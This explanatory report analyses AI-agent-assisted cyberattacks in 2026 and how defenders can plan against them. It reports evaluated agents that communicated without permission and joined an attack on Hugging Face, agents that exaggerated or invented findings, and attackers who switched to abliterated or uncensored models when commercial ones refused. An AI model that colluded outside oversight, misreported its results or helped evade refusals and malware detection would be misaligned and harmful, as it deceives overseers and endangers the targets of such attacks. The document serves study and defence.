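A test in early September used far more agents against a single target. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar (2026) describes telling about 100 agents to break into any of his online accounts. They ran separately for five hours on three abliterated models, which he hosted on rented hardware. He told them little about himself beyond his name, to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with no inside knowledge.

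The agents got into three accounts through flaws in old projects that Shankar had built and left online. They got into two more with passwords, at least one of which they guessed by varying a leaked password. They also tried social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) 16 times. They failed to get into Shankar's main email, password manager or bank accounts, and found no previously unknown flaws in other companies' software.

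Shankar had an easier job than BOSSAI's operator. His agents all had the same goal and didn't need one another's results, so he didn't have to paste anything between them. He also used another model to watch the runs and flag agents that were interesting, risky or stuck. The agents still exaggerated. They claimed to have found six software flaws, but three had no real impact or were unconvincing. Shankar knew his own accounts and projects, so he could judge the claims more easily than a stranger could.

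The models also seem to have worked better for him. He says that abliteration has little effect on a model's intelligence. If so, the BOSSAI operator's problems probably came less from removing refusals than from using models of modest ability and having too little computing power, both of which money can fix. Refusals by commercial models will then become less of an obstacle as open-weight models improve and hardware gets cheaper.

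The test showed that someone with freely available models, rented hardware and simple instructions could start from a name and compromise five accounts in an afternoon. It had only one target, Shankar, who had consented to it, so it can't show how often the attack would work on other people. Even if Shankar had been picked at random, one success with one person would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Using 100 agents doesn't narrow that range, because they all attacked the same person.

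Shankar isn't a typical target either. Three of the five break-ins relied on projects he had built himself, and he estimates that 99% of people don't keep sensitive data on things they built. But other people may have weaker passwords or no password manager. The agents' failure to reach his most important accounts is limited evidence of safety, because they had only five hours and he thinks better instructions and coordination could have improved the results substantially. But they also triggered more than a dozen password reset emails, which might have alerted someone who wasn't expecting an attack.

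Shankar could consent to attacks on his own accounts, but not on behalf of the companies whose login pages the agents tried. He was also betting that the agents wouldn't find a new flaw in someone else's service within a few hours. A larger study would need permission from many volunteers and a way to keep the agents from harming anyone else.

### Operators who mean well

Honest operators have as little attention to spare as criminals do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation communicated with one another without permission in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three outside investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

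### Whether to outlaw large swarms

CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* describes how the attack on Hugging Face intensified fears that "swarms" of agents could work together to cause harm. In the same month, September 2026, Tom Davenport proposed outlawing large swarms.

The limits of human attention are a good argument for a ban. If nobody can follow what 1,000 agents are doing, nobody can be relied on to stop them in time. A ban would make law-abiding companies run smaller fleets and let authorities act before a fleet had done any damage. AI companies and hosting firms could help by capping the number of agents each customer runs.

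A ban on large swarms would do little to stop criminals like BOSSAI's operator. He had only 12 agents, which few people would call a large swarm, and most of the attacks ran on models that no AI company could monitor. Criminals who already break into computers also have little reason to obey a limit on agents.

A ban would also stop useful work, such as OpenAI's 10,000-agent mathematics project, unless the law exempted research. An exemption broad enough to cover that project might also have covered the evaluation that went wrong in July.

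A swarm is also hard to define. A law that counted agents would need rules for one agent that starts 50 helpers for a minute each, and for an operator who splits a fleet between several accounts. A law that covered only agents working together would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation when it began, because the company intended those agents to work in isolation, and they became a swarm only when they started communicating.

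The danger of a fleet depends more on what its agents can access than on how many there are. A thousand agents that prove theorems on an isolated computer are less of a threat than ten with internet access and a list of stolen passwords. Lawmakers could require any company that runs a large fleet to test that its isolation works, keep records of what the agents do, and have someone on duty who can shut them all down. BOSSAI's operator would have ignored these rules too, but the companies with the biggest fleets are easy to find and have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

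## Which attackers to plan for: banned accounts and recovered logs

BOSSAI's operator was short of computing power and had no known link to a state. Security planners have usually ranked such people among the least serious threats, assuming that an attacker with little money and no staff can't do much damage. Two studies from 2026 help test that assumption, one of accounts that an AI company banned and the other of logs that attackers left exposed.

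### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, advises AI companies on how to protect their models from theft. It ranks attacks by the resources behind them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
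| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (insiders have less, but start with access) |
| Standard operation by a leading state | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State support, such as legal cover |
| Top-priority operation by a top state | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

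RAND combined funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into this one scale, and acknowledged that it was a simplification. The scale works best if these resources rise together, which was a fair assumption when more work required more people and difficult work required experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) says cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects partly because it is hard to assemble enough experts.

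RAND also asked experts how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with various methods against an average technology company with basic security. They gave an amateur a 40–60% chance of exploiting a known flaw if the company hadn't installed the fix, but at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown one. They gave a crime syndicate a 60–80% chance of doing the latter.

### Why agents don't fit the scale

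The level of the largest Cairn cluster depends on what one measures. Its estimated cost of $5,000, and the possibility that one person ran it, suggest a professional opportunist. But if each of the 1,200 attempts took the 23 hours typical of a successful one, the agents worked for 27,600 hours, or about 15 years of full-time employment. RAND's crime syndicate, which can reasonably be read as ten people working for six months, would supply only five years. An hour of agent work may be worth much less than an hour of expert work, but even at a third of the value, the cluster would match the syndicate.

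Expertise has also become easier to obtain. RAND had earlier given people a set of hacking challenges, chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours. Almost no one, even among participants with technical backgrounds, solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. It solved each in under an hour, using simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and the whole set cost less than $20. Nobody was defending the practice systems, though, so the result applies best to neglected computers.

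Some parts of the scale still apply. RAND's experts gave a lone attacker at most a 20% chance of bribing or blackmailing an employee, compared with 60–80% for a syndicate, and agents don't obviously change that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five levels unchanged. But the experts consulted for that paper rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's ability.

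### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes banned accounts with too little detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It records 13,873 uses of AI for these techniques.

Each account received a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat, including the user's intent and technical skill. Up to 35 more were for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically. The last 30 were for actual or potential impact.

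Guru and colleagues added these points, whereas traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. An account with 30 points for threat, 25 for the model's contribution and no known victim would score 55 by addition but zero by multiplication. Addition makes it easier to notice a dangerous account before it does harm, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers say better detection may explain part of this. Users also asked less often for help building attack tools and more often for help inside a victim's network, such as listing its user accounts. The clearest sign of a high-risk account was using AI to move from one computer to another within a network. Only 54 accounts did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared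 with 46.8 overall.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for roughly 8% of the variation. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, and an expert and a beginner who both type "scan this" look much alike. Errors in the grades would weaken the measured correlation, so the true one may be stronger.

Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. They define orchestration as connecting a model to tools and linking the stages of an attack so that the model can continue on its own. Their main example is a state-sponsored group that scored the full 100 points using 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

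The example is persuasive, but the study couldn't measure orchestration across all 832 accounts because the catalogue has no entries for it. Accounts that used only the chat interface scored about as high as those that used coding agents, which fits the conclusion poorly because agents make orchestration much easier and the scoring added points for using them. The data give more support to the narrower claim that what users ask AI to do indicates risk better than how skilled they seem.

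Most of the techniques attackers asked for help with were familiar. According to TechTarget, researchers who used Anthropic's data for Verizon's annual data breach report found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

### What attackers' own logs add

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, concluded instead in August 2026 that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. It based this on the logs that coding agents leave on a user's own computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed these logs by mistake.

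One person with little understanding of programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. They already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but they couldn't fix the software without the model, which increasingly refused to help. At the other extreme, the operators of a harness called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents with 15 written playbooks. Hephaestus could research a victim, break in and set up lasting access without human action. Talos found that it had succeeded several times, mostly in Southeast Asia.

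Between these extremes, attackers often had one kind of skill and lacked another. A French-speaking attacker, whom Talos rated as a better operator than programmer, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords. The system collected data from 54 of the 9,180 computers on its target list, or 0.6%. Another person knew the bulk email business well but left all the programming to AI. They noticed when the delivery figures looked impossible and told the model to find out why, but a fault in how the system signed its messages persisted throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the mail.

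The email case suggests that knowing what a good result looks like can matter more than knowing how to produce it. It also makes "skill" hard to rate as a single quantity. Talos judged skill from the same logs that recorded the results, so an attacker whose project worked would seem more skilled. Talos gives no figures for how strongly skill and results were related.

AI wasn't always responsible for an attacker's success, either. A Turkish-speaking attacker broke into file-sharing programs, many of which still had their default password, and used the computers running them to mine cryptocurrency. Up to 582 computers mined at once, and records show the attacker got paid. The same person used AI to look after servers, but Talos found nothing directly linking the AI to the mining software.

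### Whether the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying the AI's help was, whereas Talos looked at what attackers managed to do with it. The person with the hijacked televisions had a harmful aim and got working attack software, which would probably earn a substantial risk score, but Talos saw someone who could barely keep the software running. Both descriptions can be right, and a correlation of 0.28 is still consistent with skill having some effect.

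Orchestration can also be a skill, since somebody had to divide up the work for Hephaestus and write its playbooks. But once a harness exists, people who couldn't have built it can still use it, as many of Cairn's users did. The attacker's ability should therefore matter less when good harnesses are freely available. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could give people of varying ability the same harness, set them against practice networks with active defenders, and count the break-ins.

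Both studies miss the attackers who are best at hiding. The banned accounts belong to people who used Claude, got caught and left a detailed enough record. Changes in Anthropic's detectors can therefore change which accounts appear in the data. One person can also hold many accounts, as did the operator in Bangladesh who had 29 on Claude.

Talos's sample over-represents careless attackers. If half of all attackers were careless, and researchers found logs from 10% of the careless ones but only 1% of the careful ones, about 91% of the attackers in the sample would be careless. Comparing the two studies can't correct this bias, because both miss attackers who hide well.

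### A lone hacktivist and two undergraduates

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes people who achieved far more than one would expect from RAND's scale. In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies supplying their software. The attacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

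This person paid little or nothing for the AI. They wrote a program to search public software packages for AI keys, the passwords that let software use a paid AI account, and ran the campaign on stolen keys for a month. One of their methods used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and worked on at least four sites. RAND's experts had given even a capable lone professional only a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.

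The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, some of which included people's political opinions. They also built a dark web search engine that combined stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, so anyone who found it could look up people connected to the targeted movement by name. Publishing the data was enough to cause the harm, so the hacktivist, unlike the man in Addis Ababa, didn't need a buyer.

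Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level hacktivist into a serious threat. The company doesn't say how skilled the person was beforehand, and someone able to design such a search engine may already have been a good programmer. The case is strong evidence of what one person can now do, but weaker evidence that a beginner could do the same.

In another case, Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha targeted about 50 organisations. They took students' personal data from an education company and reached a retailer's internal systems. Their agents also searched for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one automated process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Separately, the group used its own laboratory to confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product.

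CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to two undergraduates. Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, so the group may have been larger. Anthropic also calls the operation espionage and says some of the material collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't say the group worked for a state. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so this looks more like the start of a professional career than the work of ordinary amateurs.

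### What the state-sponsored group had

The group with the maximum risk score was Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Its success rate was probably lower than the hacktivist's, but its targets were probably better defended.

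The group relied mainly on free security software, which it connected to Claude through its own harness. Claude did 80–90% of the practical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At four hours of work for each ten-minute review, one person could keep up with 24 such intrusions at once. A small criminal group could therefore have enough people for the break-ins themselves.

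The state group had an advantage before and after a break-in. It chose targets for their intelligence value, and people made the most important decisions, such as when to start an attack and what data to take. Human review was necessary because Claude sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that didn't work. After some intrusions, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer operations. A lone attacker has no other team to hand access to, and can't easily read thousands of stolen documents or wait a year for the right email to arrive.

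A state can also protect its hackers from prosecution, and RAND lists this protection among the resources of its top two levels of attacker. But this group wasn't especially good at hiding from its AI provider. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report put more effort into secrecy. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group also spent several days analysing a stolen vision system for drones, which was worthwhile because it had a use for the knowledge.

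### A threat model for the ordinary attacker

The ordinary motivated attacker is one person, or perhaps two or three, with some technical knowledge and no backing from a state or large gang. The cases suggest the following assumptions.

| Part of the threat model | What to assume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Quick money from any easy target, or harm to a chosen one | Cairn's attacks on shops, the hacktivist |
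| Budget | Up to a few thousand dollars, with AI possibly free | Cairn's estimated $5,000, stolen AI keys |
| Access | Whatever is exposed to the internet, plus leaked passwords | Nearly all the break-ins |
| Patience | Hours for one target among many, a month or more for a chosen one | Cairn, the hacktivist |
| Secrecy | Enough to take the data, but little effort to stay hidden for long | Exposed logs and control panels |
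| Likely mistakes | Leaving evidence in the open, believing false findings, failing to get paid | Addis Ababa, BOSSAI |

Even RAND's amateur budget of $1,000 now pays for 200 attempts at Cairn's estimated $5 each. Attackers using stolen keys don't have even that limit. Anthropic found that affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

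Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's finding that such tools are faster but less stealthy and leave obvious traces. They suit an attacker who wants to copy a customer database quickly and doesn't care if the owner notices afterward.

Attackers still find it hard to get paid, even with AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes a single attacker who used agents for most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation. But the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack encrypted the victim's data with no way to recover it. A victim in that position has no reason to pay but still loses their data, so an attacker's incompetence doesn't always protect the victim.

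Defenders shouldn't rely on the other mistakes in the table either, because researchers mostly study attackers who made them.

The attacker's goal matters most in deciding how much protection to buy. A small shop can plan mainly for someone who will give up and try another shop. A political party, newspaper or campaign group should also expect someone who keeps trying for a month and would be satisfied with embarrassing emails. The hacktivist also attacked such organisations' software suppliers, so those suppliers may need to plan for their clients' enemies. An organisation with secrets that a foreign government wants still needs to plan for RAND's top levels.

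### Which defences suit this attacker

Basic security comes first because it works whichever model the attacker uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' first level of protection includes password rules and a second proof of identity at login, which they say add little burden. Together with installing updates promptly, these measures would have blocked many of the break-ins in these cases. But an organisation facing someone as persistent as the hacktivist should also prepare for a breach, by deleting data it no longer needs and keeping some older backups where an attacker can't reach them. The hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

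Decoys work well against noisy agents. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos suggests monitoring unused addresses inside a company's network. Employees have no reason to contact these addresses, so any scan of them deserves investigation. An agent that tries everything will probably scan them, but a patient spy might not. Monitoring them should also cost much less than having AI analyse all of a company's traffic, which Biasini warns is expensive.

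AI companies can look for misuse across an account's whole history. A single request to scan a server may be innocent, but an account that scans 40 unrelated companies and then sorts their customers' data is much harder to explain. But honest testers do similar work. Talos found one apparently legitimate researcher with more than 40 findings from a company's private reward programme for reporting flaws. Banning everyone with similar activity would hurt the people who get flaws fixed.

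Identity checks can reduce this problem by letting honest testers show who they are. Anthropic runs a verification programme for some higher-risk security work so that defenders can keep using its models for it. Safeguards that relied on a user's unsupported word often failed in Talos's cases, so checking the claim is an improvement. But an attacker with a stolen key appears to be the key's owner, who may have passed every check. The hacktivist deliberately mixed their requests with the owners' normal traffic. Spending limits and alerts on AI keys would help owners notice this sooner.

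AI providers can also share what they know about attackers. The FortiGate attacker and the man in Addis Ababa each used two companies' models, so each company could see only part of the operation. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan influence operator shows that sharing can work. But sharing also makes errors more harmful, because a researcher whom one company wrongly bans could lose access everywhere. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence along with the account details, and by each deciding for itself whether to ban someone.

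Legal deterrence should work better on ordinary attackers, who have more to lose than state hackers and usually have no government to protect them. A student who hopes to work in security, for example, has a career at stake. Deterrence is weaker where local police won't cooperate with foreign investigators, and it does little to stop people who don't expect to get caught. Police can also pursue the people who buy stolen data. In the BOSSAI case, they reached the suspects through an alleged customer. Having fewer willing buyers would make it even harder to sell the data, which is already the attacker's most difficult step.

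### What open-weight models change

Account monitoring, identity checks and information sharing between providers don't work against an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately. BOSSAI's operator did this after commercial models refused to help him.

Talos describes a similar switch by a Spanish-speaking attacker who was looking for flaws in apps inside the messaging service Telegram. A commercial model resisted, so the attacker moved to an uncensored one, which worked quickly and well. In at least one case, the agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw money.

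A security analyst told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require more expertise and computing power. Provider-level defences should therefore work best against the least skilled attackers. But this protection is weakening, because open-weight models are catching up in hacking ability and underground markets now sell altered models and ready-made attack services.

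An attacker running a private model still has to reach victims over the internet. Companies that rent out servers can act on complaints about attacks even if they can't see what the model is doing.
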